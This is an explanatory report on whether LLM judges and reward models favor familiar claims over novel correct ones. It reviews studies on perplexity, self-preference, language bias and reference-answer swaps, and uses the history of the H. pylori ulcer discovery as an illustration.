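# Do LLM judges and reward models favor familiar claims over new correct ones?

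## How models grade text, and four meanings of "familiar"

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers built LLMs to write text and now also use them to grade it. LLMs mark exam answers, compare chatbots, assess papers and research proposals, and produce scores for training other models. Two kinds of grader do most of this work. An LLM judge is a language model prompted in ordinary words to score an answer or choose between answers. A reward model is trained on preference data (records of which of two answers someone liked better) to give any answer a number.

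Both kinds of grader learn from existing text and opinion, so they might give a true claim a lower grade because it is rare in that text, absent from it or contrary to it. This report calls such a claim a novel correct claim. Whether graders do this is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which of at least four meanings of "familiar" is used.

### LLM judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways to use an LLM judge, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same three.

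In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and returns a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. This takes only one judgment per answer, but the scores can shift when the judge model changes, and they may not reflect small differences between answers. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Relative verdicts tend to be steadier than absolute scores, but they require many more comparisons, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Judges also tend to favor whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues asked for each verdict twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

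The remaining method is grading against a reference answer, which the judge is given as the standard of correctness. This helps most when the judge may not know the subject. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten math questions, with the answers shown in both orders, it passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) define the verdict as a function of only the question, the reference and the candidate answer, so the judge's own opinion should not affect it. But they found that judges often disregard a reference that contradicts what they learned in training.

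The usual argument for trusting LLM judges is that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This is good evidence that its grades match human preferences, but much weaker evidence that it grades new claims fairly, since people may also favor familiar claims.

### Reward models

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the part that outputs words with a small layer that outputs one number, then train the result on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The standard training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 that turns the results of paired contests into strengths. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in full. With r(A) for the score of answer A, the formula is:

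P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −log P(preferred answer over rejected answer), averaged over all pairs. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two. When it trails, the training step changes the model strongly toward reversing the order.

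The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect the result, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. The formula also doesn't include correctness. The model learns whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

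Developers use the resulting number mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model limits this adjustment, and it also favors text that is likely under the starting model, whatever the reward model's scores. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If a new correct answer scores even slightly below a familiar one, the user never sees it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a third use, filtering training data.

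The Bradley-Terry method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, fits a 72-billion-parameter language model with one added layer to human preference pairs in a single pass through the data. But the two kinds of grader have become less distinct, because many developers now use LLM judges to produce the preference data for reward models. Newer graders called typed decision models fall between the two kinds, returning a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text.

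### Perplexity

One sense of "familiar" has an exact measure. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a given model to predict, and lower means more predictable. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, defines it as the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, with a root taken to correct for length:

perplexity = (1 / P(text))^(1/N), where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words)

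Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, each given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is 1/64. Its inverse is 64, whose fourth root is about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each color a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text. A model trained mostly on red, which gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text. So a text that is predictable under one judge model can be unlikely under another.

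Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a surprising claim in conventional prose can have almost as low a perplexity as a platitude. If a model gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the one token that carries the new claim instead has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to about 2.13.

### Four things called familiar

Text can be familiar to a judge in four ways. Its wording can be predictable, meaning that the judge assigns it low perplexity, whatever it claims. It can make a well-known claim, meaning that the claim, or a name in it, occurs often in public text, whether the claim is true or false. The claim can agree with the judge's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training rather than from the prompt. Finally, the text can resemble the judge's own output, because the judge or a related model wrote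 it or because it has the same style.

The history of stomach ulcers shows how a claim can be familiar in one of these senses but not in another. Around 1980 most doctors blamed peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum) on acid, with stress and lifestyle as major causes. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes how specialists argued over which drugs and operations best reduced the acid. The stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria to survive long. The philosopher Paul Thagard describes what happened next in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997). In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy. Barry Marshall, a doctor in training, joined him in 1981 and designed a study of 100 patients. By October 1982 they knew that only patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, carried the bacteria, and that all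 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer did. Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society suggesting that the bacteria might cause ulcers. The society rejected the report, although it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting.

The claim was correct. *The Lancet* published the study in 1984, and ten years later a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended treating ulcers with antibiotics. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005) on Marshall and Warren's prize, the bacterium causes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ones. A popular false claim to compare with it is that spicy food causes ulcers, which *Nobel Prize for H. pylori Discovery* lists among the long-held views of the time.

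If an LLM judge whose training text ended in 1982 were given Marshall's claim in the ordinary prose of a medical abstract, it could predict all but a few words. The claim itself would be little known, and the judge would classify it as false. If the same judge wrote an essay defending the bacterial theory and later graded it, the text would be in its own style and very predictable to it, but the judge would still classify the theory as false. If the claim about spicy food were written in dialect with odd spelling, the wording would be hard to predict, but the claim would be widely known.

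How famous a claim is also differs from whether a model believes it. The spicy-food story appears many times in today's text, often next to a correction, so a model trained on that text can recognize the story and still reject it. A model may also believe a fact that few pages mention. Lee and colleagues varied belief and fame in separate tests. To vary belief, they replaced the reference answer with the judge's own answer to the question. To vary fame, they replaced it with the names of people who draw either very many or very few Wikipedia page views.

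Resemblance to the judge's own output is the hardest to separate from predictable wording, since models usually assign high probability to their own text. Because of this overlap, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suspected that judges which seem to favor their own output are really favoring low perplexity, and they found some evidence for this. The two kinds of familiarity still differ in principle, because plenty of predictable text comes from other sources.

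### When favoring the familiar is an error

For the judge of 1982, familiarity and correctness cross to give four cells. (The fungus is made up.)

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Drugs that suppress acid heal most ulcers | Spicy food causes ulcers |
| **Novel** | A bacterium causes most ulcers | A fungus from houseplants causes most ulcers |

A judge that favors familiar claims correctly accepts the claim about drugs and rejects the one about a fungus. It is wrong in the other two cells, where it accepts the claim about spicy food and rejects the one about a bacterium. The last error is a false rejection, which means rejecting a correct claim. Whether the preference is worth having depends on how many claims fall in each cell and what evidence comes with each claim.

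Most surprising claims are false, so some preference for familiar claims is reasonable. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* explains that people who doubted in 1983 that bacteria caused ulcers had data on their side. Acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, though the ulcers tended to return when patients stopped the drugs. Researchers had also blamed microbes for other diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, without proving it.

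The same article describes John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who concluded in 1958 that ulcers were caused by an infection and began treating patients with antibiotics. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript in 1966. Lykoudis was largely right, but he offered testimonials and never identified or cultured a bacterium. By 1984, Marshall and Warren had cultures, biopsies and a study of 100 patients. A sensible grader should therefore have given the same true claim much more credit in 1984 than in 1966.

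Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should raise a grader's belief in a surprising claim. Suppose that one surprising claim in ten is true (a round figure for the example; nobody has measured it for surprising claims in general), and that a certain kind of evidence turns up for 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Of 1,000 surprising claims, 100 are true and 900 are false, so the evidence turns up for 90 true claims and 90 false ones. A grader that sees this evidence should therefore raise its belief in the claim from 0.1 to 0.5.

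A judge that stops at 0.2 has made a mistake, but one verdict isn't enough to identify which. It may have started from too low a prior, about 0.027 instead of 0.1. Or it may have started from the right prior but underweighted the evidence, treating it as 2.25 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, when the correct factor was nine. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would distinguish the two mistakes. Belief should then rise to 0.9, but the judge with the low prior would reach 0.69, and the judge that underweights each piece of evidence would reach only 0.36. The second mistake is worse for anyone with a new result because additional evidence raises the judge's belief much less.

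A judge should count a low prior against a claim only when it must estimate truth from incomplete evidence. The prior should play no role when the judge grades against a reference answer, and very little when the judge can check every step of a proof. The four kinds of familiarity also differ in their value as evidence. If many sources repeat a claim, or a well-informed model believes it, that is some evidence that the claim is true. Predictable wording is weak evidence, and the fact that the judge wrote an answer is no reason to prefer it when the answers are equal in quality.

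### What counts as bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from error by their causes. It defines bias as a systematic shift in the verdict caused by something irrelevant to the task, such as tone or length, while the quality of the answers stays fixed. It defines error as misjudging quality because the judge lacks knowledge or reasons badly, and it classifies the "familiar knowledge bias" of earlier work as error. Its example is a question about the sentence "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The correct reading is that the awkwardness remained, but a judge may prefer an answer in which the speaker broke the ice, as in the common idiom.

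The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, since more knowledge would cure the mistake about the idiom but not a fondness for long answers. It fits new claims badly, though. Familiarity is not irrelevant to truth, and if a judge's gaps in knowledge fall mostly on unusual items, the author of a correct new result loses out whatever the cause. A definition by outcome is more practical here: bias means unequal error rates among items of equal correctness. For correct claims,

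bias = P(judge accepts | familiar, correct) − P(judge accepts | novel, correct)

and a similar difference applies to incorrect ones. Wataoka and colleagues use a measure of this form, which they took from research on fairness in classifiers, where it has the name "equal opportunity".

When evidence is thin, even a judge with an accurate prior will reject more new truths than familiar ones. Evidence that raises the probability of a surprising claim from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise that of a more familiar claim from 0.5 to 0.9. A gap in error rates between new and familiar truths therefore proves a fault in the judge only when the material it is given settles whether the claim is correct. Otherwise, the question is whether the gap is larger than an accurate prior would produce.

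Overall accuracy can look healthy while the gap is wide. Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on pairs that included one answer by GPT-4. Where humans preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. Where humans preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278, or 42.5%. The bias is 0.52 on a scale where zero means none. Pool the cases and GPT-4 agrees with humans 88% of the time, because the pairs on which it did badly were few. (Human preference stands in for correctness in this test, so any taste that GPT-4 shares with people stays invisible.)

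New claims are rarer still. If a judge grades 1,000 correct answers, 20 of them novel, and accepts 95% of the familiar ones and 40% of the novel ones, it accepts 939 in all, or 93.9%. Removing the bias completely would raise that to 95%, a gain few people comparing judges would notice.

To find such a gap, an experimenter has to change one attribute while keeping correctness the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) did this with eight typed decision models. A typical one picked the better of two answers 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time when the better answer had an emotional tone. Well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the grader is right on average, did not prevent this. It also matters which answer is changed, because a grader that dislikes a feature gives a wrong verdict only when the better answer has it.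 If every new claim in a novelty test were false, a judge biased against new claims would score very well.

Malik and colleagues' benchmark for reward models includes "Ties", a set of 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones. The model with the highest benchmark average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on Ties, while another with an average of 80.5 scored 90.6.

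The answer key can hide a bias too. To label answers for their test of factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues asked two language models whether each answer was accurate and kept the label only when both agreed. This is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, but if both models wrongly reject a correct claim, the test labels it as an error and counts a reward model as correct for giving it a low score.

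## Do judges prefer predictable wording?

Several studies have found that LLM judges favor text with low perplexity, and do so more strongly than people who grade the same text. This may explain why judges seem to favor their own answers, since a model's own writing is easy for it to predict. Work from 2026 only partly supports this explanation. Perplexity accounts for a modest share of judges' preferences, and training that makes a model's writing much more predictable hardly changes which answers it prefers as a judge.

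### The perplexity explanation

The explanation comes from Wataoka and colleagues, who measured how much eight judges favored their own answers. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. GPT-4 had the largest bias, the 0.52 gap in agreement rates described earlier. Two small open models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, also clearly favored their own answers. The other five judges had biases close to zero, and three slightly undervalued their own answers.

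Judges were not told which answer was their own, so Wataoka and colleagues looked for a cue in the text. For each pair, they computed the difference in the judge's perplexity between the two answers, given the user's question. They binned the pairs by this difference and counted how often the judge and the human each chose answer A in each bin. If judges responded only to qualities that people also notice, both rates should change with the perplexity difference at about the same pace. For four of the six judges in this test, the judge's rate changed faster.

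They then separated the pairs that included one of the judge's own answers from those that didn't. For four of the six judges, an answer whose perplexity was lower by a given amount won about equally often in both groups. They concluded that self-preference may be a preference for low perplexity, which a model's own answers happen to have.

The weak point of the analysis is that it leaves out GPT-4, the judge whose bias most needed explaining, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters as judges, then added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The Llama models also responded to perplexity more than people did, but Chatbot Arena had no human votes on answers by those models, so their results don't measure self-preference.

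The explanation doesn't fit all the small models either. One of them, oasst-pythia-12b, favored low perplexity more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than those of other models, as was the case for every judge in the test. If the explanation were right, it would have overvalued its own answers, but it slightly undervalued them.

GPT-4's bias may also have a cause other than predictable wording. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may reward answers that follow its own policies, such as stating a limitation before answering. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. The human preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

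If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, judges should stop favoring their own output once perplexity is roughly equal. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested nine open judges, comparing only the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. On a coding benchmark, the judges wrongly passed failed tests 1.48 times as often for their own programs as for those of unrelated models. On an instruction-following benchmark, the ratio was 0.94, indicating no self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges grade sets of pre-written sentences selected by the judge itself or by other models, so the wording could not reveal which model had made the selection. Self-preference disappeared after controls. They read this as evidence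 against familiarity as the explanation, since each judge's own selection should still have been the most familiar to it. But the same result would be expected if judges were responding to wording. The size of self-preference is also disputed. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty.

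### Likelihood and scores

The idea that judges reward predictable text slightly predates its use to explain self-preference. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) called it "familiarity bias" in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 grade 1,600 summaries that experts had already graded, 16 for each of 100 news articles. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it gave a 5 had an average of 5.34. For the experts' grades, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36.

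The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is large, but different grading habits could explain some of it. A grader that gives the highest and lowest grades only in extreme cases will show a bigger contrast between the top and bottom groups, even if it ranks the summaries in the same order as everyone else. GPT-4 never gave a 1 for coherence, and the experts did.

A second result is harder to explain in this way. GPT-4 also tended to give a summary a lower grade when the news article it summarized had higher perplexity. The articles' perplexity averaged 8.32 for summaries that GPT-4 gave a 2 for coherence and 6.51 for those it gave a 5. For the experts' grades, the averages were 7.67 and 7.63, so the article's predictability made no visible difference to them. A grade for a summary's coherence should not depend on how predictable the article is. However, Stureborg and colleagues measured perplexity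 with an older GPT-3 model, so these figures reflect how predictable the text was to a model related to GPT-4.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, built human judgment into the measure itself. They asked whether a judge overrates likely text, which they called likelihood bias, and defined it as

bias score = ρ(log P(output | input, task), judge's score − human score)

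Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that the judge's disagreements with people are unrelated to how likely the text is. Ohi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B as judges on two tasks. The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama2-13B on turning structured data into English sentences, and 0.43 and 0.21 on correcting grammar.

The breakdown by criterion matters more here than the totals. A judge has some reason to consider likelihood when grading fluency, because fluent text is usually likely text. It has much less reason to do so when grading relevance, which depends on whether the sentence reports the right data. Yet GPT-3.5's bias was higher for relevance (0.43) and correctness (0.36) than for fluency (0.26). This is some of the best evidence that predictable wording affects grades that are supposed to be about content.

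These numbers are less certain for two reasons. GPT-3.5, which showed the stronger bias, did not provide likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used those of Llama2-13B instead. The formula also uses the probability of the whole output, which falls with each added token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a ten-token sentence has a log probability of about −6.9 and a twenty-token sentence about −13.9, although both have a perplexity of 2. A judge that overrated short sentences would therefore appear to overrate likely ones.

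### Good writing is also predictable

All these results are correlations, and differences in text quality could produce them without any preference for predictability. Garbled sentences, contradictions and abrupt changes of subject are faults that also make text hard to predict. If quality had a correlation of 0.6 with a judge's grades and −0.6 with perplexity (both figures are invented), grades and perplexity would have a correlation of −0.36 even if predictability had no effect on the grades.

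Comparing judges with people is meant to account for quality, since people respond to it too. The comparison works only if people notice the same faults and grade as consistently as the judge does. Careless or hurried votes correlate less with everything, including perplexity, so a consistent judge would look biased by comparison. This is a worry for the Chatbot Arena votes, which come from the public. It's less so for the news summaries, where the experts agreed with each other more (0.659 on a standard measure of agreement) than GPT-4 agreed with itself when it graded the same summary several times (0.587).

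Style can also bias a judge's novelty scores. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B grade 200 short stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without telling it who wrote them. Users of a Reddit writing forum wrote half of the stories, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. Llama gave the AI stories an average of 4.90 for novelty and the human ones 4.20. It gave every AI story a perfect score on six qualities, including originality. Human readers saw little difference in novelty, giving the AI stories an average of 3.18 and the human ones 3.03. Llama wrote none of these stories, so it was favoring something that AI-written stories have in common.

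Perplexity is a possible explanation, since the judge's scores on all eleven qualities fell as perplexity rose, even those for originality and novelty, where one might expect the opposite. But human graders' scores also fell slightly with perplexity, and among the AI stories alone, the correlation between perplexity and the judge's scores was very weak and positive. Part of the overall correlation must therefore come from the contrast between AI and human stories, which differ in many ways besides predictability. This contrast doesn't explain all of it, because the correlation was still negative among the human stories. The AI stories are also a poor test, because the judge gave nearly all of them top marks, so its scores barely varied.

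The human grades are also less reliable than they seem. Each story received 2.2 ratings on average, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. They could read the stories in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones. Anyone who read those translations saw AI wording in both the human and the AI stories, which might be why they found the two groups so similar.

### The same answer in another language

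Translation is a better test because it changes the wording of a claim but not the claim itself. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. They showed seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to favor the English answer whether or not it was correct.

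English makes up a large part of models' training data, so this might be the perplexity effect again. To check, Zhou, Luo and colleagues measured the perplexity of each exam answer. An answer can have high perplexity merely because the judge would have phrased it differently, so they first had the judge answer the question freely. GPT-4.1 then fitted each exam answer into the judge's phrasing, and they computed perplexity only on the words that carried the answer.

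The difference in perplexity between two answers had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so perplexity alone accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Even at the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

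To measure the extra effect, Zhou, Luo and colleagues fitted two equations to the judge's preferences. One used only perplexity. The other added a constant for each pair of languages:

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log perplexity) + γ(language pair)

Perplexity does not fully explain M-Prometheus-14B's bias against answers in Yoruba. The γ terms would add nothing if language bias were only perplexity bias, but they added the most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

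The split between perplexity and language is uncertain because nobody checked GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand, and errors in the perplexities would make perplexity look less important than it is. The correlation may also overstate perplexity's influence. If a judge can answer a question correctly, the correct answer will be more predictable to it, and it will also choose that answer. This produces a negative correlation on exam questions even in an unbiased judge.

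### Following judges through training

If judges do prefer predictable text, they might acquire that preference in post-training, the steps that turn a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant. Post-training is known to make a model's writing more uniform. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked whether it also narrows the model's preferences as a judge. If it does, a model that learned to write more originally would get no credit for it from a judge with the same training.

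They used two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a version after each training stage. In both families, a base model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from ranked pairs of answers. OLMo-2 adds a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

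Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability by using the base model of the other family to compute each story's average surprise per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Short texts tend to score as more surprising because the first few words of any text are hard to predict without knowing what it is about, and a short text has few later words to bring the average down. One OLMo-2 "story" consisted of the word "Silence" and scored 6.2, a perplexity of almost 500. To solve this, they put the writing prompt before the story and averaged over the story alone. Without this step, researchers could mistake a judge's bias against short answers for a bias against surprising ones.

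The stories became more predictable after training. Those from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising than those from the base model, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. The perplexity of Zephyr's stories fell from about 8.2 to 4.9 after SFT.

Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't follow instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini did not ask for a verdict. They showed the model two stories, A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which one was better, and read off the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next word. They averaged over both orders and fitted the equation

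P(judge picks x over y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories. If training narrowed the judge's preferences, b would become more negative from one step to the next.

The value of b barely changed during post-training. For OLMo-2, it went from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 at the end of training. The stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so the judge's lean toward the more predictable one grew from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.8. For Zephyr, b moved in the opposite direction, from 0.024 at the start to 0.076 at the end. These estimates are rough because there were only ten prompts, so Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated an upper bound on how much the lean toward predictable stories could have grown. The bound was 2.7 points for an average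 pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in surprise. They worked it out after seeing the results, and it may be somewhat too low. It also covers only growth during post-training, and OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly toward predictable stories.

### When "creative" stops working

A model that can't judge stories still produces probabilities, but a preference calculated from them is meaningless. If a base model can't judge but its trained version can, the change could also look like a bias introduced by training. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tested whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the real story in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

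For this check, they asked the judges which story was "better" and which was "more creative". The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the real story.

| Judge | "Better" | "More creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 88% | 13% |
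| Zephyr after DPO (final) | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed on "better", and every trained judge failed on "more creative". Most of the failing judges simply answered "A" in both orders. Zephyr after SFT did something odder and chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", with no requirement that the text make sense. (The "better" question contained a slip, "The more better response is", but the two SFT judges also passed with correct grammar.)

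When the prompt asked for creativity, these small models either showed no judgment or favored nonsense. For anyone who wants a judge to reward originality, this may be a more immediate problem than a preference for predictable wording. The result also shows that the direction of a bias can depend on one word in the prompt, so a finding about how judges treat unusual text may not carry over to a differently worded question.

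The competence check is easy to pass. The same judges did little better than chance, 50% to 70%, at noticing when a story had been swapped for one that answered a different prompt. The judges are also small models by current standards, they judged fiction, and none read stories by models from its own family. The result is evidence that post-training in general doesn't create a strong preference for predictable text, but it can't rule out such a preference in a large judge that grades essays or scientific papers.

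### Trying to separate predictability from quality

The design had another weakness, which Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix. The two stories in a pair always came from different steps of training, and stories from later steps were more predictable. So a judge's preference for predictable stories would look much like a preference for the work of better-trained models. They needed pairs of equally good stories by the same writer that differed only in predictability.

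The researchers tried three ways to get stories that differed in predictability from the final Zephyr model. Asking it for a response with a probability below 10% did not make the stories less predictable, and if anything made them slightly more so. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, increased surprise by 0.77 per token. Selecting ordinary stories that already differed in surprise gave a gap of 0.18.

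The two authors then read four pairs from each of the last two methods without knowing which story was which. For coherence, they gave 2 out of 5 or lower to three of the eight less predictable stories and one of the eight more predictable ones. In one of the low-scoring stories, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries". The authors thought the more predictable story was better in six of the eight pairs, so a judge that preferred it in those pairs would have been making a reasonable choice. They gave up there without running a judge on the pairs.

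Eight pairs and two readers are too few to establish a general rule, particularly since four of the pairs were chosen for being extreme. But the failed attempt shows why the correlations in earlier studies are hard to interpret. Anyone who makes text less predictable and finds that judges give it lower scores has to show that the text is still good before attributing the lower scores to predictability.

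### From wording to claims

Even if judges prefer predictable wording, they would not necessarily mark down new claims, because a new claim in conventional prose barely changes the perplexity. In the earlier example of a 100-token answer, the one very improbable token raises the average surprise by only 0.062. OLMo-2's final judge had the strongest preference for predictable stories of any trained judge in Nik Khah and Bahreini's test. If its slope of −0.069 applied here, the answer would lose 0.4 of a percentage point because of the new claim. The judge might still reject the claim because it conflicts with what the judge has learned, but perplexity would explain very little of that rejection.

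An improbable token raises average perplexity more in a short answer. In an answer of four tokens, the same improbable token raises it from 2 to about 9.5. Because the claim is most of the text in such an answer, average perplexity can't be used to tell an unusual claim from unusual wording. This affects the exam answers in the cross-language study more than it affects stories or essays.

None of these studies varied how well known a claim was while keeping its wording equally predictable. The stories make no claims that could be true or false, and in Chatbot Arena the standard was human preference. Ohi and colleagues came closest to testing correctness, but their judges were given the relevant data, so a correct sentence never made a claim that was new to them.

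A preference for predictable wording could still hurt new work indirectly. A researcher who writes in a second language, or who has to invent terms for a new idea, may produce text that is hard for a judge to predict. The Yoruba answers are an extreme case, where a correct answer is at a disadvantage even though its content is the same as in English. An author may be able to reduce this disadvantage by rewriting the text in conventional prose without changing its claims, but that would not help if the judge treats the claim itself as false.

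## Do judges prefer well-known claims?

An LLM judge could favor a well-known claim because it has learned that the claim is true, or because the claim, or a name in it, is famous. These causes are easy to confuse, since many famous claims are also true. The best controlled test suggests that the cause is knowledge rather than fame. Judges often reject an answer that contradicts what they learned in training, even when the instructions make that answer the standard of correctness. If anything, famous names make judges less lenient toward such answers.

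### Swapping the reference answer

Lee and colleagues tested how judges grade when the reference answer contradicts the judge's knowledge. They started with a question and its correct answer, such as the number of University of California campuses, which is 10. They then replaced that answer with a wrong one, 126, to make a second reference. GPT-4o wrote a sentence stating each answer, and these two sentences were the candidates. Pairing each reference with each candidate gave four grading tasks per question. In each task, the judge read the question, one reference and one candidate, and decided whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The right verdict was "correct" when the two matched and "incorrect" when they didn't, even if the reference was wrong.

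The thirteen judges were three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NaturalQuestions-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (largely "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers go out of date.

Lee and colleagues made the wrong references in two main ways. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, such as a number for a number or a person for a person. Some of the results were very odd, such as a reference naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that someone might believe, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers (the correct answer is volcanoes). They kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen judges considered it wrong.

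To measure how much the swap mattered, they computed

gap = accuracy with the original references − accuracy with the swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and relies on its own correct knowledge would have a gap of 100 points, because it would get every verdict right with the original references and every verdict wrong with the swapped ones.

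On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Eleven of the thirteen judges lost 40 points or more. The gaps were smaller on the other datasets, such as 27.1 points for GPT-4o on PopQA and 37.3 on NaturalQuestions-Open. Plausible swaps also lowered accuracy less, by 22.0 points for GPT-4o on SciQ. Larger models weren't consistently better, and none of the prompts that Lee and colleagues tried on GPT-4o closed its gap.

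### Two ways to get it wrong

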